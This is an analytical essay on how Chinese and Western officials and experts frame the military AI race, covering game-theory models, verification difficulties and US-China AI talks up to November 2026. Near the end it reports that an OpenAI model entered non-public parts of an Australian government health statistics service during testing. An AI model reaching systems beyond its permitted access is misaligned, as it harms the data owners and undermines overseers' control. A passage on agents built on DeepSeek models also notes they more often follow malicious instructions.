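The Chinese government may be insincere in its warnings, but Chinese experts' fear of escalation isn't a show for foreigners. In Allen's view, the best evidence of insincerity is the definition that China gave the UN in April 2018, which was so narrow that a ban would have barely constrained it. China won praise for supporting a ban and kept all its programmes. Yet Chinese experts give much the same warnings to one another. Most of the articles that CSET and Bresnick studied appeared in Chinese journals for a professional audience, and their writers had little reason to invent a fear of escalation for readers in Beijing.

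A government could also issue warnings to slow its rivals. Kania's account of legal warfare, in which the PLA uses law to constrain an opponent, supports this reading, but the best evidence is what some Chinese strategists hope to gain from AI. A think-tank scholar told Allen that the United States would spend too much on aircraft carriers and other mature systems and too little on the technologies that could make them obsolete. If so, AI gives China a chance to overtake the United States, and American restraint would keep that chance open. Victor Gao of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, came close to saying this in September 2026. *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that he accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and said China would never let any country dominate the technology, while remaining committed to strengthening its own position.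 But Gao holds no office that lets him speak for the government. And if China does mean to slow the United States, it has tried only half-heartedly, since it has never attached a draft treaty to its papers on military AI in general.

Perhaps different parts of the state want different things, since the Foreign Ministry gains from new rules and the PLA gains from new weapons. Diplomats and scholars raised the dangers with Allen in 2018, while the general from the Central Military Commission talked about catching up. This would explain why the warnings are so much vaguer about weapons than about ethics or trade. But rivalry between ministries can't explain why Xi, who heads both the party and the military commission, gave both kinds of instruction. In the summer of 2026 he asked a conference in Shanghai to keep AI under human control, and he also told the Politburo to put more of it into the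 armed forces.

Allen suggests that China may fear a race and join it anyway. He writes that "lamenting arms race dynamics while aggressively participating in them" is a common story in international relations. For example, in September 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, warned of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons and announced a new missile defence system in the same speech.

Many articles in Chinese journals make an argument similar to that speech. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* quotes a 2017 article by Wang Li, who worked for a state electronics group. Wang reported that the leading military powers believed the next arms race would be over AI, warned that "being backward means being under the control of others", and concluded that China urgently needed to catch up. CSET found that experts often used the gap with the United States to justify faster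 research, and that they tended to overestimate American capabilities, sometimes because they relied on outdated projections. CSET compares this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

This last reading fits the evidence best. It explains both the fear expressed in the journals and the spending on drones, without assuming that Chinese officials are unusually dishonest. But it rests mainly on what experts write, and it doesn't establish whether China would hold back if the United States did. CSET could not say either.

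### Why two different governments would issue the same warning

CSET mentions that critics often call Beijing's public statements "cheap talk", which in game theory means talk that has no direct consequences for the speaker and binds nobody. A simple model shows why such talk can't settle the matter. Suppose China and the United States each choose either to build AI weapons or to refrain. The table scores each outcome from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) for two imaginary Chinese governments, one that prefers mutual restraint and one that prefers to lead alone.

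| China's choice | America's choice | Score if China prefers mutual restraint | Score if China prefers to lead alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 4 | 3 |
| Build | Restrain | 3 | 4 |
| Build | Build | 2 | 2 |
| Restrain | Build | 1 | 1 |

Both hypothetical Chinese governments do better when the United States restrains itself, whatever they do themselves. If China builds, it scores 3 or 4 when the Americans hold back but only 2 when they build. Either government therefore has a reason to warn the world about an arms race and ask Washington for restraint. If the Americans build, both governments build too, because building then scores 2 and restraint scores 1. An observer would therefore hear the same warnings and see the same drones under either government.

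A Chinese government that prefers mutual restraint and one that wants to lead alone would act differently only if the United States restrained itself. The first would then restrain itself too, while the second would build up its military, and each would score 4 instead of 3 by doing so.

Even the more peaceful government will restrain itself only if it is confident enough that the United States will do the same. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to American restraint. If the scores measure how much it values each outcome, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is greater than one half. A Chinese government that thinks American restraint unlikely will therefore build, and its warnings may still be sincere. For the government that prefers to lead alone, building is worth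 one point more than restraint at any value of *p*.

The same calculation applies to Washington. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can still build if each doubts the other, and each then scores 2 instead of 4. The threshold of one half depends on the scores chosen. The table also leaves out the possibility that a government builds a little, builds in secret, or worries about a third country.

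### Acts that would tell them apart

The State Council Information Office says that in nuclear matters, "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance" at present. For AI, declared intentions are the least useful evidence, because both governments in the table would declare the same ones. An act is more informative if a government that wants to lead alone would lose more by it than a government that would be content with mutual restraint.

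China claims to have sent signals of this kind about nuclear weapons. The white paper says China showed its wish to avoid a race by conducting the fewest tests of the recognised nuclear powers and closing weapons plants in Chongqing and Qinghai. It lists no similar steps for AI. Such steps could include cancelling an AI programme that the PLA wants, or accepting a ban on autonomous weapons that covered some of China's own.

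The best test would be China's response to American restraint. Suppose the United States gave up plans for software that autonomously tracks China's mobile missile launchers, which CSET says American leaders should think hard about before building. China could respond by ending its search for AI that finds American submarines. If it sped up that work instead, the evidence that China wants to lead alone would be much stronger. Outsiders could once have seen part of China's response in its procurement notices, but Probasco and colleagues report that the ones they used are no longer online.

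Publishing rules for the PLA would be an easier step but weaker evidence, because a government could publish them and still try to lead in military AI. The Pentagon has a public directive on autonomy in weapons, and Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent in 2020. A Chinese directive that required a person to approve certain attacks would show that the diplomats' demand for human control had shaped military policy, which would count against the idea that the diplomats and the armed forces are divided.

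Tighter limits on drone exports would be welcome for other reasons, but they wouldn't show whether China's warnings are sincere either, because a government that wanted to lead alone would also have good reason to keep its best drones at home. Chinese experts in CSET's study worried that their advances would spread abroad and had taken steps to keep technology from reaching the United States.

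## How do Western analyses of the AI race differ?

American officials also warn about an AI race, but they usually worry about losing it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in June 2026 that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

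Western and Chinese views are more fairly compared when the speakers hold similar roles. Bessent's remarks belong with those of Chinese ministers and with official white papers, and Paul Scharre's articles belong with those of Chinese scholars. Comparing Bessent with Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar who fears accidental war, makes America look reckless and China prudent. Comparing Zeng Yi, the Chinese weapons executive, with Scharre gives the opposite impression, because Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, fears wars too fast for people to control. Even comparisons between similar roles are inexact, since American think tanks answer to no ministry.

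Most Western writing on the subject comes from Washington, and much of it from one think tank, CNAS. CNAS takes no position as an institution, and its researchers disagree with one another.

### The case for winning

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made the fullest official argument for winning the AI race in its final report, published in 2021. Congress had set up the commission to give non-binding advice, and its 15 members included technologists, executives and academics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair.

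In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* in the NSCAI report, Schmidt and Work described China as an AI peer in many areas and took seriously its ambition to lead the world within a decade. They expected AI-enabled attacks that only AI-enabled defenses could stop, so they thought staying out of the competition would leave the United States exposed. They also saw a contest of values, because China was using AI for surveillance at home and increasingly abroad. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the same report, added that the country with the most productive economy would be best placed to lead the world. The commission wanted the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it", starting with $40 billion for research, a new technology council in the White House, and "AI-ready" armed forces by 2025.

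China's State Council had used much the same language in its 2017 plan, which aimed to seize the first-mover advantage and lead the world in AI by 2030. It is hard to tell from the two documents which government wanted a technology race more.

The commission did not think winning would be enough to keep the country safe. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* lists what arms control experts had asked the commission to recommend: human control over every decision involving nuclear weapons, automatic "tripwires" to stop command systems from escalating without a person's approval, and talks with Russia and China. The final report included some form of each.

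Members of President Trump's cabinet have been blunter. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played on *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast from Brookings, a Washington think tank. The remark is short, and Burgum may want talks as well as a win. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the UN Security Council that improper use of AI could "erode deterrence" and "create destabilizing effects", language that a Chinese ambassador could also have used.

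R. David Edelman, who worked on cyber diplomacy and technology policy in the Obama White House, suspects that American officials often adopt the idea of a race after choosing a policy. Ryan Hass, who interviewed him on a podcast, observed that the administration uses the idea to justify more energy production and fewer rules for AI companies. Edelman thinks the idea has deeper roots in Chinese policy, though officials in both countries exploit it.

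### Competing while limiting the danger

Another group of Americans wants to stay ahead of China and also talk to it about the risks. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) lists five ways military AI could make war or a nuclear threat more likely. Four resemble the fears of Chinese scholars: hurried or misinformed decisions, escalation involving drones, surveillance that exposes hidden forces, and attacks on command systems that press each side to strike early. The fifth is that many small improvements could add up to a Chinese military advantage.

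Jacob Stokes, who co-wrote the report, told a US congressional commission that this last danger was perhaps the most likely. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, points to maintenance, logistics and training, where AI could let the PLA get more fighting power from each yuan. If these gains together tipped the military balance towards China, the risk of conflict could rise. A ban on autonomous weapons or a rule on human control would not address this danger, because uses such as ordering spare parts are uncontroversial.

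In nine recommendations, CNAS said the United States should restrict China's progress in AI for military and repressive uses, keep its own forces at the cutting edge, and negotiate confidence-building measures with Beijing. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, has since defended a similar policy, which he calls "managed competition". According to 80,000 Hours, which republished an interview with him, Sullivan wants the two countries to "compete like hell" with guardrails that prevent conflict, and he thinks no grand bargain can end their long-term rivalry.

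Competing through technology controls can undermine the talks that this policy also calls for. Chinese officials say the controls destroy the trust that talks need. CNAS proposed keeping the controls narrow and avoiding "self-defeating steps", but since 2023 Washington has extended them to rented computing power and threatened sanctions over distillation. Sullivan's guardrails also have to survive under successors who may care only about competition.

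### Is it an arms race at all?

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, rejects the term "AI arms race". He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries at the same time, caused by their competition rather than by domestic politics. Military budgets had normally grown by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%.

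Scharre accepted that the United States and China were comparable rivals, as Wallace's definition requires, but argued that military spending on AI was too low to count as an arms race. The Pentagon spent an estimated $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. He also pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association had made the same comparison two years earlier to argue that nobody could ban military AI.

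In an interview with Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025, Scharre said that the competition was still "clearly not an arms race", because AI took only about 1% of the defence budget. He called it an "adoption competition", since American laboratories' lead of six to 12 months over Chinese ones makes no difference on the battlefield if the US military is five or ten years behind the laboratories. This directly challenges Bessent and the Chinese officers who fear they may never catch up.

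The spending argument weakened six months later. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for a single office that tests and develops autonomous systems, about 242 times the previous $225.9 million. That was 3.6% of a total request of $1.5 trillion, which was 42% larger than the year's budget, an increase well beyond Wallace's threshold.

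The request still doesn't prove that an arms race has begun. The money may not be spent, and only $1 billion of the office's money was in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Wallace also required abnormal growth in at least two countries, caused by competition. Competition with China is part of the explanation here, since the office absorbed an earlier programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific.

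Whether AI competition counts as an arms race depends largely on the definition. If reacting to a rival's build-up is enough, the PLA's search for software that finds American ships is evidence of a race, however little the software costs. Wallace's stricter test has the advantage of excluding ordinary modernisation, but it works badly for AI because a cheap update can change what an expensive weapon does.

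Scharre thinks the competition is dangerous whatever it is called. He describes it as a security dilemma over speed, which Chinese analysts also fear, and compares it to high-frequency trading. When trading programs react to each other in milliseconds, prices can collapse before anyone understands why. Regulators have introduced automatic halts to trading, but no regulator could do the same in a war.

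Scharre also worries that militaries will field systems before testing them. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Rushing to meet a funding deadline, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow pattern that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. Foreign rivalry did not cause this rush, but Scharre expects it to add to such pressure.

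Paul Scharre argued in Foreign Affairs in 2019 that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, which would make everyone rush. For this reason, he urged governments in 2021 to stop talking about an "AI arms race". His advice applies to Beijing as well, because a Chinese paper that warns of a race in order to prevent one could still persuade American military leaders that they are in one.

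Others object to the phrase for economic reasons. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) recommended a mix of competition and cooperation. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says the idea of a race obscures the differences between the United States and China. American laboratories are trying to build artificial general intelligence, while the Chinese government mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and public services. If he is right, each country could reach its own goal and claim to have won.

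### Chinese models as a threat in themselves

In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) criticises talk of a race from the other direction. A CNAS researcher who used to work on AI policy at the State Department, Remler thinks it distracts Americans from what Chinese models can already do. If a Chinese system can run a cyberattack by itself, it endangers the United States whether or not an American system is better. Policy based on rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

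He examines models from seven Chinese developers and sorts the risks into three domains. The "kinetic" domain covers military power, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The "cognitive" domain covers censorship, surveillance, influence campaigns and espionage. The third domain is economic dependence. In each domain, the party may use a model directly, or the model may cause harm simply because foreigners adopt it. Many Chinese models are cheap and open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

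Some of Remler's evidence concerns ordinary carelessness. Software agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those based on American models to follow malicious instructions. That gives a bank good reason to avoid them, but the flaw also endangers Chinese users and doesn't show hostile intent. Remler accepts that any capable model without safeguards carries some of these risks. He considers the political system more important, because a 2017 law obliges every Chinese organisation to help the intelligence services. The law establishes what the party can demand, but not how often it has demanded it of AI companies.

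None of his six recommendations involves talking to China. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release, and the State Department to meet a core group of allies every month. He also recommends cybersecurity alerts, testing standards for cloud companies, classified tests and regular reports on Chinese AI. By June 2026, the US government had published only three assessments, all of them weeks or months late.

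His case for judging threats in absolute terms is sound within limits. But a Chinese official could apply it to American models, which are more capable, and conclude that they endanger China no matter who is ahead. If both governments reason this way, neither gains security by leading, and each has grounds to treat the other's best civilian model almost as a weapon.

### The two countries compared

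The table separates officials from experts. The experts in each country disagree among themselves, so their columns give leading views and not a consensus.

| | Chinese government | US government and its advisers | Chinese experts | American experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the race is | A military build-up that China says it will not join | A contest for the lead in AI, sometimes called an "arms race" | A struggle for military advantage, fed by fear of falling behind | A security dilemma (Scharre), or a distraction from absolute threats (Remler) |
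| Who drives it | "A certain country" | China's ambition to overtake | Often the United States; Qi includes both | Both governments (Scharre), or the Chinese party-state (Remler) |
| Worst outcome | Strategic instability | A world in which China leads | A war by accident, perhaps nuclear | A war too fast to control (Scharre), or Chinese attacks and dependence on China (Remler) |
| Remedy | Restraint, human control, fewer technology barriers | A lasting lead, export controls, better testing | Military strength together with new rules | Narrow controls, testing and talks (Stokes), or scrutiny of Chinese models (Remler) |
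| Forum | The UN | Allies, with some direct talks | A crisis channel with Washington; an international code | Direct and Track II talks (Scharre), or allied meetings (Remler) |
| Transparency | Intentions and policies first; disclosure is voluntary | Published principles and more openness from China | Quick exchange of facts in a crisis | Exchange of information about testing |

The US and Chinese governments mean different things by a race. Burgum used the word "arms", but much of what the US government does to win the race concerns power stations and companies. China's State Council Information Office has said China will not engage in an arms race, which leaves it free to pursue a technology race as fast as it can. Both governments could therefore be telling the truth while their competition in military AI continued to grow.

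Chinese and Western officials disagree about who is to blame for the AI race. The experts seem closer to agreement, but comparing them needs care. Scharre faults an American air force official for stressing speed, and he cites a 2019 study that found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close" to ensuring safe AI. Chinese officers have less freedom to write this way about the PLA, so the scarcity of such criticism in their articles is weak evidence that they think China blameless.

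Western and Chinese analyses agree most about accidental escalation. Edelman imagines an incident involving a downed aircraft or a rogue anti-aircraft system with some AI in it, after which two governments cannot explain to each other what happened. A Chinese official described almost the same scenario to Gregory Allen in 2018. Scharre doubts that a collision between drones would lead to full-scale war unless leaders wanted one, though some might feel compelled to look strong. Edelman also recalls that 15 years ago people expected cyberattacks to force decisions at "network speed", but the United States has mostly kept the freedom to choose when and how it responds. Governments may keep that freedom with AI too, at least when deciding whether to go to war, though a ship's crew under missile attack has less choice.

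Experts in both countries also want humans in control, which many people in Washington do not expect of China. People there often argue that an authoritarian government will automate more because it distrusts its own people. Scharre hears otherwise from the serving and former Chinese officers he meets, who are sceptical of AI and talk about keeping humans "above the loop", meaning in a supervising role. The doubts that Bresnick found in Chinese journals also contradict some American accounts. Stokes thinks the party's desire for control could lead it to distrust a machine it cannot understand, or to prefer that machine to an officer who might disobey. American generals say they want a human "in the loop", but Scharre notes that this is not official US policy.

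When proposing remedies, Western analysts disagree most sharply about export controls, and the Americans among them are also divided. Stokes calls the chip controls smart. CSET found that Chinese experts feared escalation, but it still advises Washington to keep advanced chips from the PLA and avoid racing towards unproven weapons. Chan thinks the controls slow Chinese laboratories now but push China to build a self-sufficient chip industry. Edelman asks whether American restrictions strengthened the economic nationalists in Beijing and so created the rival that Washington feared. The Chinese government makes a similar complaint, though Edelman still wants the United States to stay at the frontier.

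Western and Chinese positions are closer on rules. Stokes suggests that the two countries begin by ranking military uses of AI by risk, which resembles the "tiered and categorized regulation" that China's Foreign Ministry asked for in 2021. Scharre considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic, but China's proposed ban covers almost no weapon that an army would want, so he and Chinese diplomats disagree less in practice than their statements suggest.

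Each country prefers the forum that suits its advantages. China has supporters at the UN, and the United States has more allies with advanced technology. Remler interprets China's support for the UN as a campaign to rally developing countries and exclude non-governmental organisations. That is consistent with China's emphasis on state sovereignty, but smaller countries have their own reasons to prefer the UN to monthly meetings of American allies.

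Differences over transparency matter most for verification, which means checking whether a state keeps its promises. Scharre proposes that governments volunteer information about how they test military AI, and he thinks spending on testing would convince others more than speeches would. Stokes proposes exchanging selected facts about testing with Beijing. Neither plan would reveal how well a weapon performs in combat. The Chinese government prefers to declare its intentions, which gives outsiders even less to check.

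### How Western specialists read the 2025 white paper

China's attitude to disclosure dominates Western commentary on the 2025 white paper. Three specialists published readings within two weeks of its release, and they all found more continuity in it than the official talk of a "new era" suggests. Mokry compared it with China's earlier white papers on arms control:

| White paper | State of the world | Subjects it added | China's role |
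|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Cautious optimism after the Cold War | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction; cuts in conventional forces | A "reliable force for peace" |
| 2005 | A "crucial crossroads" | Missiles, outer space, landmines, small arms | A constructive supporter of treaties |
| 2025 | A deep crisis, for which the United States is to blame | Cyberspace, AI, technology controls | A "key promoter" of arms control |

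All three contain the promise never to join an arms race, the pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and the claim that China keeps only the forces it needs. This repetition makes the pledge on AI weaker evidence of a new policy, because China has extended an old formula to a new technology. It also gives the formula some weight, since Chinese governments have kept to the same declared principles for 30 years while their forces changed enormously.

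Mokry credits China with a more active role in writing rules. She finds no detail on how the UN would govern space and no answer to Western requests for openness about China's growing nuclear arsenal. She expects China to promote norms in new fields and to resist any limit on its nuclear forces. She also doubts that developing countries will accept China's claims to be responsible while Chinese-made weapons spread through African wars.

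*How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) is more sympathetic. Rust, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, did not expect China to reveal more about its arsenal and doubts that greater openness would have been a good sign. In his view, secrecy helps protect China's missiles, so ending it could mean that China was giving up its defensive posture. He thinks China tacitly admits in the white paper that its arsenal is growing. He also thinks it hints that, now surer its forces would survive a first strike, it may accept voluntary steps to reduce nuclear risks.

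Rust also explains a disagreement that affects talks on AI. American officials tend to ask for guardrails and ways to manage a crisis. Chinese officials answer that the two countries should first improve relations so that crises do not arise. The white paper condemns the "hypocritical" practice of creating crises while calling for lower risks. Beijing thinks a hotline could make it safer for the United States to continue its patrols near China, while Washington thinks that refusing to plan for accidents makes them more dangerous.

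Clarke (2025), writing for the University of Technology Sydney, draws the least hopeful conclusion. He thinks Beijing's main aim is to make nuclear deterrence between China and the United States more equal, with arms control second. China may not consider talks on limits until its arsenal is at least as strong as that of the United States.

Rust and Clarke both rely on the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, who describes a tradition in which China, as the weaker nuclear power, put modernisation and secrecy ahead of reassurance. Clarke uses this to explain why China will wait for parity, while Rust cites Wu's suggestion that a China more confident of its arsenal might now be ready to reduce risks. Events could test these predictions, since China could start talking with far fewer warheads than the United States has if it only needs an arsenal that can survive an attack, but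 will wait much longer if it wants parity.

Parity is even harder to judge in AI. Scharre points out that a government can count a rival's aircraft but cannot easily tell whose swarm software is better, so China might never know that it had caught up. The three readings give little help with this problem, since Mokry spends a few sentences on military AI, Rust mentions AI in passing, and Clarke does not discuss it.

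### Quoting the other side

American and Chinese analysts read each other's work and sometimes adopt each other's warnings. Scharre takes the idea of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions, from Chinese writers, including Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. Similarly, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association borrowed the idea of "flash wars" from Europe. When an American and a Chinese expert give the same warning, one may have read the other rather than reached it independently.

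Borrowing from Chinese sources is harmless when the source is clear. Stokes cites a 2019 paper by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua for his account of Chinese fears for the country's nuclear deterrent, and he attributes the fears to experts. Other surveys of Chinese writing support his account. Borrowing becomes a problem when a Western author presents a single clause as state policy, as Allen nearly did with CAICT's words on arms races.

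Remler makes the opposite case in a similar way, picking "challenges to existing social order" and "supply chain safety" from the list of risks in the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework and concluding that Chinese AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense". The framework does list both items, but it also covers loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, which are safety concerns in any Western sense. Officials in Washington could quote Allen's clause to present China as a partner or Remler's items to present it as a police state, depending on which policy they already preferred.

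Translation adds to the problem. Mokry notes that the Chinese phrase translated as "a certain country" can be ambiguous between one country and several, while the official English version is unambiguous. She also quotes Chinese wording that requires AI to "always" remain under human control. The State Council Information Office left "always" out of the corresponding English sentence on weapons systems, so a diplomat who quotes only the English text will hold China to a weaker standard than the Chinese text sets.

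## Could an agreement be verified, and what have China and the United States tried so far?

The PLA scholar who told Gregory Allen in 2018 that he supported something like arms control for AI also named the main obstacles: AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. Because AI software is cheap, a state could break a ban without a budget or factory that foreign spies might notice. Because it is easy to copy, many armies and armed groups outside a deal between Beijing and Washington could use the same software. Monitoring is the most serious difficulty for the two governments. Even a government that prefers mutual restraint will build weapons if it doubts that its rival is holding back, and verification is meant to remove that doubt.

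### Why missiles are easier to inspect

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched crews destroy the weapons. This worked because missiles are large, come from a few known factories and take a long time to replace.

Suppose a treaty allows a country 100 launch sites, and the country hides a forbidden missile at each of ten sites. Inspectors who visit ten sites at random have about a 67% chance of finding at least one missile. Now suppose the treaty instead bans a program that lets a drone attack without an operator. The owner can delete the program shortly before the inspectors arrive and reinstall it after they leave. The inspectors then have almost no chance of finding it, however many drones they open.

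Reading the software would not reliably show whether a country is complying either. Much of a modern AI system's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that it learned in training, and engineers can't easily tell from these numbers what it will do in battle. An inspector who studied the system closely enough to find out might also learn how to fool it. Even a government that is keeping its promise therefore has good reason to refuse inspection, so a refusal is poor evidence of cheating. China also has reason to refuse because secrecy helps protect its missiles from a first strike.

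In 2019, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association doubted that the great powers could agree to control algorithms, and it blamed poor relations. Better relations would make inspectors more welcome, but the inspectors would still face the same technical problem.

### What governments could check instead

Rules on conduct are the easiest to check, because the other side can usually see a breach. In 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, and each crew can judge whether the other follows them. A similar rule could keep armed drones a set distance from the other side's crewed ships. A radar operator can measure that distance without knowing about the drone's software. Some Chinese scholars want an international code of conduct for military AI, but the government's position papers contain no rule as specific as a set distance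 for drones.

Governments could also compare how they test AI before using it. A visitor can read a test plan and watch a trial without seeing the code, though this doesn't prove that the army tests all its systems in the same way. American officials can test many Chinese civilian models themselves, because the models are open-weight and can be downloaded. Chinese officials can't do the same with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both companies keep closed (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). In its 2022 paper on autonomous weapons, China suggested exchanging experience through case studies and workshops, which would let each army choose what to show.

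Outside observers can hardly tell whether a human controlled a particular decision, because a missile fired by an officer looks the same as one fired by a program. After an incident, a government could produce a record of who gave the order, but it could also forge one. Altering a record later would be harder to hide if the army sent the other side a short digital fingerprint of each record as it was made, since any change would show when the army released the full record. A record that was false when it was made would still pass. The limit China insists on most, human control, is therefore among the hardest to check, and China has not proposed a way to check it.

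Large computing sites are easier to find because they need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Outside researchers have estimated the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. But the size of a site does not show whether its owner is training a medical model or a military one. To find out, inspectors would need access to the machines or their records. A limit on computing also would not cover the software in a small drone.

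China's papers on military AI do not propose inspecting computing sites, and its government has a strong reason to be wary of the idea. A freeze on computing power at present levels would make Nvidia's large lead over Huawei permanent, so China is unlikely to accept one. The United States is unlikely to accept an equal limit, which would require it to give up most of its advantage.

In its 2025 white paper, China favours voluntary openness about intentions. This can show other countries that China has a policy on human control, but it doesn't let them check whether a unit on a disputed coast follows that policy.

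### The official talks

None of the agreements that Beijing and Washington have reached on AI includes inspection.

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | An exchange of views, with no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Probably the decision to hold an AI dialogue |
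| September 2026 | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng in New York | A first dialogue; an American proposal for incident notices |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Talk of "minimum guardrails", which they did not define |

In Geneva, the American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on technology. Neither side could resolve the other's complaint in a day, and the talks stalled.

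The Lima statement went further, but Beijing took time to agree to it. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. In July 2024 China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in protest at arms sales to Taiwan. This suggests that Beijing hesitated more because of its relations with Washington than because it wanted to let machines launch nuclear weapons. Secrecy is another likely reason, because a promise of human control would prompt questions about how that control works, and soon about China's warning systems and chain of command. China also prefers to ask other nuclear states to promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

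Biden and Xi avoided these questions by limiting their agreement to the decision to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't mention the software used to detect an attack and warn leaders, and it includes no way to check compliance. Neither government can prove that the other is keeping its word. But each leader has reason to keep the promise whatever his rival does, because handing the decision to a machine would mean giving up his own power over these weapons.

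Trump and Xi's 2025 meeting in South Korea is best known for a truce over trade and minerals. AI returned to the agenda in 2026. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the leaders' meetings in Beijing in May and Washington in September produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. The idea of a dialogue probably dates from the Beijing meeting, since China's Commerce Ministry was already saying in early September that the two presidents had agreed to it.

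The first session took place during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a brief notice of 21 September, described the wider consultations as candid and constructive but gave no details about AI. Three days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Commerce Ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism. US Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had met Vice Premier He Lifeng, said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

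Bessent and He deal mainly with the economy, and neither has authority over weapons. They are well placed to discuss chips and commercial models, but the armed forces would be the first to deal with a clash between two drones.

Publicly, Trump was rejecting limits on AI. He told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control it. On 24 September, Roytburg reports, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House a few hours later, Xi said that the development of AI must always remain under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). A government can want human control and still oppose new rules, so the two positions don't strictly conflict. But Xi had used the phrase for three years without saying what rules human control would require.

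The American and Chinese governments used different terms for the agreement that followed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places. The White House said that the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not mention it. Trump uses "super intelligence" to replace "AI", whereas researchers use it for systems far more capable than people, so it may be unclear whether a faulty targeting program counts as an SI incident.

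Bessent gave more detail in New York on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list these subjects. They may therefore have been an American agenda rather than an agreed one.

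EconoTimes also found that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they must report, or what should happen after a report. In one of its examples, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during the company's internal training and testing. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might take it for an American intelligence operation. A prompt notice could prevent that, but the American government would have to admit the intrusion before it knew how Beijing would respond. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

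On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump sounded more open to limits. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, and the same day he said he opposed strong regulation. His remarks were about his conversation with Xi and don't establish that officials held the round of talks due in November. Two days earlier, neither government had announced a date for that round.

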